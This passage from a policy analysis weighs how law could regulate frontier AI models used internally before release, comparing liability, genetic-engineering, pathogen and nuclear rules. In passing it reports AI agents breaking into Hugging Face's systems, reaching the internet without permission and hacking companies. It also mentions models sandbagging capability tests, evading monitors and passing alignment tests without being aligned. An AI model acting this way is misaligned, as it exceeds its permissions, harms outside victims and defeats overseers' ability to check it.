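The constitutional objection is strong. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example, they would be 200 times the compensation. A cap of nine times would reduce them to $45 million, so the developer would expect to pay only $4.5 million for a $100 million risk. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Supporters can cite a 1993 decision in which the Court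 upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the potential harm was much greater, but the later cases make that decision weak support.

One practical objection is that the award depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, changing the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would cut the award from $1 billion to $100 million. Juries would have to choose a figure even though specialists cannot agree on one. The method also works only if there are small accidents that share a cause with large ones, and Weil accepts that some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents first.

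Other critics distrust tort liability itself. In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House that year, proposed that developers who accept certification by private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Holding a company responsible for what millions of strangers do with its product is a hard case for tort law, but an accident during an internal test is a much easier one because the developer chose the model, the safeguards and the task.

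### Liability clauses in new bills

Legislators can remove some of these obstacles without waiting for the courts. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers strictly liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. This is close to employers' liability for their employees' torts, without the difficulties over agency law.

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft before Congress, would similarly make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description almost exactly, and the description does not require the model to have been sold or released. The clause would help victims most if it required no proof of fault and covered financial losses. Carelessness is hard to prove from outside the company, and existing rules on financial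 loss might defeat a claim like Hugging Face's. Even then, victims could recover only what the developer and its insurers were able to pay.

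## Laws in other fields that apply before anything is sold

Some laws on dangerous technologies apply long before anything is sold. The closest European parallel to internal AI use is genetic engineering, where the EU regulates laboratory work, outdoor trials and sale separately. In the United States, legal duties begin when someone possesses one of the most dangerous pathogens or builds a nuclear plant.

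### A modified bacterium from laboratory to market

Suppose a company alters a soil bacterium to supply wheat with nitrogen. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC*, which replaced rules from 1990, applies as soon as the company's scientists start altering the bacterium. The directive covers "contained use", which means modifying micro-organisms, or growing, storing or otherwise using modified ones, behind measures that limit their contact with people and the environment. It has no research exemption like the AI Act's, since laboratory work is one of the main things it regulates.

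The company must assess the risks of the work and place it in one of four classes. If it is unsure which class applies, it must use the stricter protections unless the national authority agrees that the evidence justifies weaker ones. It must also notify the authority before first using a laboratory for such work. Its other duties depend on the class.

| Class | Risk | Before work starts | Examples of laboratory measures |
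|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Keep a record of the assessment | Protective clothing |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority; wait 45 days if the site is new to this class | Restricted access, biohazard sign |
| 3 | Moderate | Get written consent, which can take 45 or 90 days | Isolated laboratory, filtered exhaust air |
| 4 | High | Get written consent, which can take 45 or 90 days | Airlock, showers, air filtered in both directions |

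If the bacterium can infect people with weak immune systems, the company might choose class 2. In a new laboratory, it could start work 45 days after notifying the authority, unless the authority objects. The authority can demand changes, set a time limit, or suspend the work. If the company later changes the work in a way that could significantly affect the risk, it must update its notification. That rule would suit AI models that developers keep retraining.

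The company must immediately report any significant accidental escape that could endanger health or the environment, even if nobody has been hurt. A similar rule for AI would probably have required OpenAI to report in May 2026, when its agents reached the internet without permission. The company can ask the authority to protect its trade secrets, but it cannot keep secret its name, the location, the class of work, the containment measures or the foreseeable effects. In contrast, California's internal-use summaries are confidential.

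The company needs written consent under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) before it can test the bacterium in a field. In this directive, "release" means deliberately putting an organism into the environment without specific containment, even on the company's own land. The company submits a technical dossier, an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The authority consults the public and has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent on the consultation or waiting for more information. The company must report the results after the trial.

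Selling the bacterium requires another consent, which lasts at most ten years. The application must include data from the trials, and other member states can object. The directive's recitals call this the "step by step" principle: a company may reduce containment and increase scale only if the results so far show that it is safe. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of companies, but it decided for itself when to widen access.

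The two directives also show which treaty powers the EU can use to regulate activity before a sale. The EU based the contained-use directive on its power to protect the environment. It based the other on the predecessor of Article 114, its power over the internal market, even though that directive covers trials that may never lead to a sale. The recitals justify this by describing trials as a necessary step, in most cases, towards new products. The same reasoning could support duties on an internal model that helps build commercial ones, but it is weaker for a model with no connection to any product.

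### Possessing a pathogen and building a reactor

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) prohibits anyone in the United States from possessing, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin without a certificate of registration, with narrow exceptions such as diagnostic laboratories. The list includes Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. A certificate covers one site, specific agents and specific activities, for at most three years. The Attorney General must assess each person's security risk before they get access, and being able to get hold of an agent counts as access. AI developers could apply the same broad definition to employees who can copy a model's weights.

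The rules set thresholds according to how dangerous a substance is. A researcher can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin. The computation thresholds in AI laws, by contrast, don't depend on what a model has learned to do. Officials can also exempt a weakened strain of a pathogen, but the exemption ends if anyone makes it more virulent again. A similar rule for AI would treat a model as more dangerous once its developer removes its safeguards for a test, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

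However, a list has to be updated as new dangers appear. The SARS virus caused an international outbreak in 2003, but these rules did not require laboratories to declare their stocks of it until 2012. AI models change far too quickly for a delay that long.

The rules for nuclear plants apply even earlier, before the reactor exists. The Code of Federal Regulations' *License required; limited work authorization* forbids anyone to begin building a reactor without a permit. It counts pouring foundations for safety-related structures as building, but not clearing the site, digging or putting up fences. Construction is gradual, like the spread of a model through a company, so the regulators listed activities instead of looking for a natural starting point. The Code's newer part for commercial plants, published in March 2026, keeps the ban on building without permission.

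A company can apply to lay foundations early, at its own risk, but officials cannot count the money it has already spent as a reason to grant the full permit. The same principle would be valuable for AI, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model will press hard for permission to use it.

Running the reactor also requires an operating licence. Stix and colleagues point out that test reactors need one too, though their main purpose is research rather than selling electricity. The applicant must submit a safety analysis and a physical security plan, and the regulator can inspect the site once the reactor is running.

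Stix and colleagues' review of other industries found more examples in American law. A company needs a permit to test an unregistered pesticide. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and may not fly over densely populated areas. Before trying out a new chemical on a few customers, a company must show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed. The review deliberately covered cases where governments regulate use before sale, so it shows that such rules are workable but not that they are typical. The EU's REACH regulation on chemicals and its rules for devices that hospitals make in-house are examples of lighter regulation.

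### What an early trigger needs

These laws work partly because officials can identify what they are regulating. An inspector can compare the vials in a freezer with an inventory, and a nuclear plant is hard to hide. A model's weights are harder to track because anyone with access can make a perfect copy and leave the original in place. But bacteria also multiply, and regulators deal with this by controlling who has access to them and where. A developer can similarly record where it stores its weights and who can copy them. Deciding when a retrained model has become a new one is harder, and an inventory needs a rule for that.

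A pathogen certificate also covers a place that officials can inspect, whether a room, a building or a group of buildings. An AI developer may train one model across several data centres, possibly shared with other companies, while its staff use the model from their laptops. Inspectors would learn little from walking between the servers, so they would need access logs, records of computing use and the ability to run their own tests.

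Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in a 2026 paper that verification makes enforcing rules on AI development fundamentally different from enforcing earlier rules on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Verification is hardest under an agreement between rival countries, each of which could hide its work. It is easier under a national law covering a handful of companies whose offices, staff and accounts officials can reach.

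AI differs most from these fields in having no agreed danger levels. Biologists can sort microbes by the disease they cause in a healthy adult. AI developers choose their own thresholds, tests measure capability imperfectly, and a model may deliberately perform badly on them. Yet the EU acknowledged in the recitals of the contained-use directive that the risks of modified micro-organisms "are not yet fully known", and it responded by requiring case-by-case assessment and stricter protection in cases of doubt. An AI law could do the same, for example by requiring stronger isolation whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model could break into other computers.

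Long waiting periods would be harder to copy. Suppose the hypothetical model needed a consent that took 90 days, and its 90-day training run ended just before staff began using it on 1 March 2027. The developer would have to apply by 1 December 2026, around the day training began and before anyone knew what the model could do, or leave the finished model idle for up to three months. Amodei's proposed waiting period would impose a similar delay, but only for AI R&D automation.

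### Alternatives to a release trigger for AI

Legislators could tie duties to the computation used in training, dangerous capabilities found in tests, the start of broad internal use, or the size of the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, favours using the developer's size.

The table shows when each trigger would take effect for the hypothetical model. The dates are the same whether the developer releases the model (version A) or not (version B).

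| Trigger | When duties begin |
|---|---|
| Planned training computation above 10^26 operations | First day of training |
| Measured capability | When a test first reveals the capability |
| Broad internal use | 1 March 2027, or later if access spreads slowly |
| Developer spending above $1 billion a year | 1 January 2027 at the latest, if the company plans to spend that much in 2027 |

**Training computation.** The EU and American laws already cover models based on the computation used to train them. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives good reasons for this. Among models of the same type, computation correlates strongly with capability, it is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can track which companies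 are doing them.

A training-compute threshold covers every very large model, including those that never leave the company, but misses smaller models with dangerous skills. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Models like this also do better with more computing time per question, which a training threshold does not measure.

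AI R&D automation could weaken the trigger further. If the hypothetical model produced a training method five times as efficient, its developer could build an equally capable successor with 6×10^25 operations, which is below the state laws' threshold but above the EU's. A developer could also exploit gaps in how the law counts operations. For example, if only the training itself counts, the developer could use a lot of computation to generate training data.

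A trigger based on measured capability is closer to the actual danger, like a list of pathogens, and can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. It misses any danger that nobody thought to test for. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that a main purpose of regulation should be to find out which abilities are dangerous.

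A developer could avoid the duties by not looking for the capability, or by testing the model too briefly or with too few tools. This is a serious flaw, because the public depends on developers to investigate their own models. Legislators could require tests at fixed points, but those points would then be the real trigger. Measured capability is therefore better for deciding how strict the duties should be than for deciding when they begin.

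A **broad internal use** trigger applies when staff start to rely on a model, even if the company never releases it. Stix and colleagues recommend that a team inside the company test each highly advanced system before internal use. A separate board, preferably made up of independent outsiders, would then decide whether staff may use it, who gets access and for what. Selected government agencies could receive a report on the system's abilities beforehand. These recommendations are for companies, but a legislator could make them legal duties.

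The trigger comes too late to cover theft or sabotage during training. It would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, unless the models involved were already in broad use. A developer could delay its duties by calling each expansion of access a pilot. Counting users would not solve this, because a few researchers can run thousands of agents. A limit on the computing power a model may use for the company's own work would be harder to avoid, and could also cover a system used mainly by other AI systems.

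Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company because of the kind of company it is, rather than because of a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation, which often depends on the size of the institution because financial products change quickly and one bad process can suddenly make a safe product risky.

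This approach covers dangers that do not belong to any single model, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of a secret training method. It also covers dangers from combining models, such as connecting a capable agent to a weaker model that can provide detailed information about biological weapons. Because it depends on spending rather than revenue, it would cover a well-funded company with no customers.

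Smaller developers are the main gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if models well behind the frontier become able to help make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer for regulating those models. A company could also divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to do this would be fairly obvious. The spending test in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would set a lower threshold, averaging about $333 million a year.

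An industry body could take the same approach. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, an idea under consideration in the US executive branch.

A spending threshold determines which companies have duties, but not when they must carry them out. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a developer might also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its AI substantially more capable or to create a serious risk, whether the decision is about a release, a new kind of training or a new system for its own staff.

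## The case for tying duties to release, and the replies

Many critics of release triggers would keep duties at release and add earlier ones. METR, for example, argues that testing before release comes too late to stop theft, secret misuse or sabotage, but still thinks such testing is probably necessary. The dispute is over whether the law should also impose any duties on developers before release, and there are serious arguments that it should not.

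### Reporting and permission

Several of these arguments apply only to strict rules, such as one that forbids internal use until an official approves it or a waiting period ends. They don't apply to a modest rule that makes developers report how they use unreleased models and what risks they have found.

Suppose staff are ready to start using the hypothetical model on 1 March 2027. If the developer only has to report, it can file a risk assessment that morning and staff can start work in the afternoon. With a 90-day wait, they start on 30 May.

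Anthropic's chief executive has proposed both kinds of rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

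Lifland's own group, the AI Futures Project, would go further. Its *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the government start with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones.

### A date that outsiders can see

A release leaves public evidence, such as an announcement, a price list and customers, so a regulator can establish when a company released a model without entering its offices. Internal use often has no such date. If the law is vague about when testing becomes use, developers may apply it differently, with cautious ones reporting every experiment and careless ones classifying all their internal use as testing.

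Experience with cybersecurity suggests that such definitions are slow to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years later there was still no agreed definition of which incidents were serious enough to report.

Legislators could respond by creating a date for internal use. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer file a hash of each new version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the hash. For a fixed number of days after filing, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. With a 10-day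 wait, if the developer filed on 1 March, staff could begin ordinary work with the model on 11 March.

The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang chose this design because a ban on further training would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing. Each later version that staff wanted to use would need its own hash and wait.

This still leaves some hard cases. Somebody must decide whether a model that fixes a real bug during a test is doing safety testing. They must also decide whether a family of models is "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait, because the rule applies only if it is. But the auditor would no longer have to work out when use began. They would instead check whether staff used a particular version for other work before a known date, which they can usually do from access logs.

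Release isn't perfectly clear-cut either, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview showed.

### Harm that comes from outside users

A model used in-house has a limited number of users, all known to the company. A released model may have millions, including some who want to cause harm. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) cites a September report in which Anthropic described people repeatedly getting round its safeguards. These people attempted, and often carried out, cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and mass surveillance, and some tried to develop weapons. Unless somebody steals the model, outsiders cannot use it in these ways until the developer gives them access.

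Governor Gavin Newsom relied on a similar idea when he vetoed SB 1047, and METR accepts part of it too.

However, Millar's list also includes attacks that no customer directed. One is the break-in at Hugging Face. In another, which Google disclosed in September, Gemini models hacked three companies' systems in May.

Counting known incidents probably makes internal use look safer than it is. Victims and outside researchers can notice what a public model does, but they usually learn about an internal failure only if the developer finds and discloses it. Google's disclosure came about four months after the attacks. The count is also a poor measure of severity, since the best internal models are more capable than the public ones.

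Having fewer users also does not help much if those users work with fewer protections. The AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not deployed safeguards internally (reported in Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

The evidence therefore supports strict duties at release, but it doesn't support waiting until release to impose any. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. Before California's legislators passed SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

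### What duties on research would cost

In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that if governments banned uncontrolled research, people would know less about how far AI has advanced and would lack the tools to protect themselves when others misuse it. He also fears that such rules would leave an unaccountable monopoly in control of AI.

A strict rule could delay safety research and other work. Researchers who study how a model deceives its monitors have to run the model. Software companies used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses before attackers did. A developer may also urgently need a new model to counter a dangerous one that is already loose.

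A reporting rule avoids most of this burden, since researchers can keep working while the company writes its report. If the company published part of that report, the public would also learn more about the state of AI, which is one of Petti's own aims.

Reporting still has some drawbacks. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to SB 53's whistleblower rules partly because people doing novel research may disagree about what counts as a risk. The same problem would affect any duty that begins when a researcher recognises a danger, but a duty to report on fixed dates would largely avoid it.

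Permission rules are much more burdensome, and Lifland has tried to estimate by how much. He assumes that, from January 2027, developers must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI R&D, and that the wait applies to every small improvement. The table shows his median estimates, which are highly uncertain, for this rule and for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has committed to trying.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-to-90-day wait |
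|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI R&D | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland counts these delays as benefits and would like longer ones, but someone waiting for a drug that a more capable model might help find would count them as losses. The two could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the rule, because they differ over how dangerous fast progress is.

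Careful drafting can reduce the burden of regulating internal use. Amodei's waiting period would restrict only work that makes future models more capable, so an unreleased model could still prove theorems or look for flaws in software. annawang would exempt safety testing and let the auditor approve early use of a named version in an emergency, for example when a patched model could stop a harmful one.

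### Reports that could leak

The three industry groups also opposed SB 53's quarterly summaries because the summaries might leak. They quoted the governor's working group, which had advised that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can fix them.

METR largely agrees. It accepts that transparency can conflict with security and does not ask companies to reveal everything. It compares good practice to that of security researchers, who do not announce a software flaw as soon as they find it.

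That advice is about how to write reports, and it does not show that developers should write none. A company can tell officials that a model evaded monitoring in 3 of 1,000 tests without explaining how it did so. If that report leaked, an attacker would learn that a weakness existed but not how to exploit it. A leak of the model's weights would do far more damage, and the weights can be stolen whether or not the developer reports.

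Leaks are a bigger problem for rules that require permission. An official deciding whether staff may use a model needs test results, descriptions of safeguards and perhaps access to the model itself, all of which are valuable to a rival or a spy. But a government that approves releases needs much the same material, so requiring approval only at release just postpones the risk.

Keeping a model secret creates its own risk. METR gives the example of an image generator without the usual restrictions, which can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. If its developer keeps it secret, somebody inside the company could use it to fool people who don't know to be suspicious of pictures that look like proof.

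### Whether officials can judge unfinished research

A regulator who examines a model at release can at least test the version the public will use, with its final safeguards. During research, the model changes from week to week and may have few safeguards. The EU's AI Office, with its small safety staff, could not follow every experiment at every frontier developer.

More staff would not solve the whole problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of losing control of AI as being at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its overseers. A model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass that test, so an official asked to approve the model might be guessing.

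This is the most convincing objection to permission before internal use. Amodei wants a well-defined process so that officials cannot make arbitrary, secretive decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a power to block dangerous deployments but warns against heavy-handed regulation. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science is so weak. He would still rather let the government make them than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

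A release gate is limited by the same shortage of skill. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Waiting for release doesn't make a model's hidden goals any easier to measure, and it gives officials less time before a launch.

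Reporting demands less of officials, because they can learn from a report without approving anything. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave society exposed. The paper proposes disclosure backed by official checks.

Cotra thinks talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about safety that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Her view suggests starting with disclosure and adding approval once there are standards to apply. That order is sensible if there are several years to follow it, but the standards may come too late if AI R&D automation is as close as Lifland expects.

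A fixed waiting period partly avoids the need for officials to judge whether a model is safe, because they only have to check that the required number of days has passed. But if tests on day 20 reveal something alarming, the rule doesn't let anyone extend the wait. The government would need a separate power to block the model, and officials would have to judge the model's safety to use it.

### Moving the work abroad

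A release trigger lets a government regulate foreign companies that want to sell in its market. A developer that wants to sell in Europe, for example, has to obey European rules wherever it trains its models. Rules on internal use don't give a government this power, because a company can do the restricted research elsewhere and sell the results later. The hypothetical developer does this without intending to when it keeps the model in California for the first month.

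The larger worry is that developers in another country will get ahead. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an essay from a Brussels think tank, observes that one company's restraint helps only until somebody else builds the same thing. It cites a Stanford report that found the best closed model only 3.3% ahead of the best open one on a popular leaderboard.

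Release rules are also hard to enforce across borders. According to CEPS, after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a model in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. Regulators can use a developer's customers as leverage only if the developer needs to keep serving them.

The more burdensome a rule is, the more likely a company is to leave. Moving a frontier developer means finding data centres, electricity and advanced chips in another country and persuading the researchers to go. No sensible company would do that to avoid a quarterly report, but it might well do so to avoid a long wait for every model, especially if only one state imposed the wait and the company had an office in another.

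Even some supporters accept that national law isn't enough for the strictest rules. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Amodei thinks export controls on chips can protect enough of that lead to allow shorter delays.

### Whether existing law is enough

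New duties may add only paperwork if the law already punishes companies for what they do internally. Negligence, computer-crime and nuisance law do not depend on a release, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. The three industry groups made a similar argument about whistleblowers, telling legislators that current law already protected employees who report unsafe working conditions or violations of the law, so one industry did not need its own rules.

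Trade-secret law illustrates both the reach and the limits of existing law. It makes stealing unreleased weights unlawful, and because American law protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it, developers have a reason to invest in security. But the claim against the thief belongs to the developer. If the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, trade-secret law gives the hospital no remedy. It also sets no minimum level of security that the public can insist on.

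Existing law also gives a regulator no routine way to learn that a dangerous model exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that regulation should not weaken liability, that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Having both liability and regulation seems right, because a lawsuit can compensate a victim but a report can warn people before anyone is harmed.

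### How a release gate could keep models in-house longer

Strict duties triggered by release could make internal use more common. They make releasing a model more expensive but add nothing to the cost of using it internally, so some developers will release later or not at all.

In version A of the hypothetical case, staff use the model for 184 days before its release on 1 September. Suppose a new law requires a government review that takes 90 days and can begin only when the public version is ready. The release moves to 30 November, and the period of purely internal use grows to 274 days, about 50% longer. The developer may not apply if it expects the government to refuse, in which case version A becomes version B.

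Patel adds that politics also discourages release. If each new public model threatens another group of workers, a company may fear that its next release will provoke the government, but it has no such fear about a model that nobody outside has heard of. Patel also argues that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model to build its successor. If so, a rule that blocks a model's release but still lets the company use it for AI R&D would shift the model from a dangerous use to a more dangerous one.

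A developer can benefit greatly from keeping a model to itself. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, as saying that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders could not use it. He said the jump in productivity let his team bring some plans forward by six months.

But developers also have incentives to release their models. OpenAI released Astra despite that advantage, since frontier developers need revenue to fund expensive research. A gate could also make internal use safer, because a company that plans to release a model has to start building monitors and improving alignment long before the review. The delay shrinks or disappears if the developer can apply while its staff are still testing the model. The net effect is therefore an empirical question.

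To find out whether a release gate prolongs internal use, researchers would need the dates on which each model entered broad internal use and reached the public, from before and after the gate took effect. Suppose the average time in-house rose from 60 to 70 days for models below the gate's threshold, and from 60 to 100 days for those above it. About 10 of the extra 40 days would probably have happened anyway, so the gate would account for about 30. Researchers would have to count unreleased models separately, because those have no release date to include in an average. They would also need to know whether staff kept using each model during the delay. Reports on internal use could supply most of these facts, which is a further argument for requiring such reports.

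The events of 2026 provide only weak evidence. The closest thing to a legal gate was the US government's order in June, which according to CEPS took Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's public release. Brinton calculates that counting the period without Fable raises the average lead of Anthropic's internal models from about 5 points to 5.4. This shows how restricting outsiders' access widens the gap, but not that the order led Anthropic to keep any later model in-house.

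Most of the other restrictions, including the limits on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's new safety requirements, were the companies' own choices, but they support one step of the argument. The debate Mills reported about keeping future models in-house arose because the companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release. A legal standard equally hard to meet could plausibly have the same effect.

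Anthropic's six-week delay in November is different because the company postponed the model's pre-training run. Its staff could not use a model that did not yet exist, so the delay did not lengthen internal use. Lifland estimates that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued.

Brinton and Patel would reverse the incentive. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal R&D, and Patel would require 90 days of public use before any internal R&D use. Under either rule, a company eager to start on its next model would want to release the current one quickly, perhaps before its safeguards were ready. Patel replies that developers should still take the time to make a model safe, and that the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research.

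Legislators could instead apply the release standard to AI R&D inside the company, so that a developer could not use a model that failed the review to help build its successor. This would be a permission rule, with all the difficulties of judging unfinished research, but a developer would no longer gain a head start by keeping a failed model for internal use.
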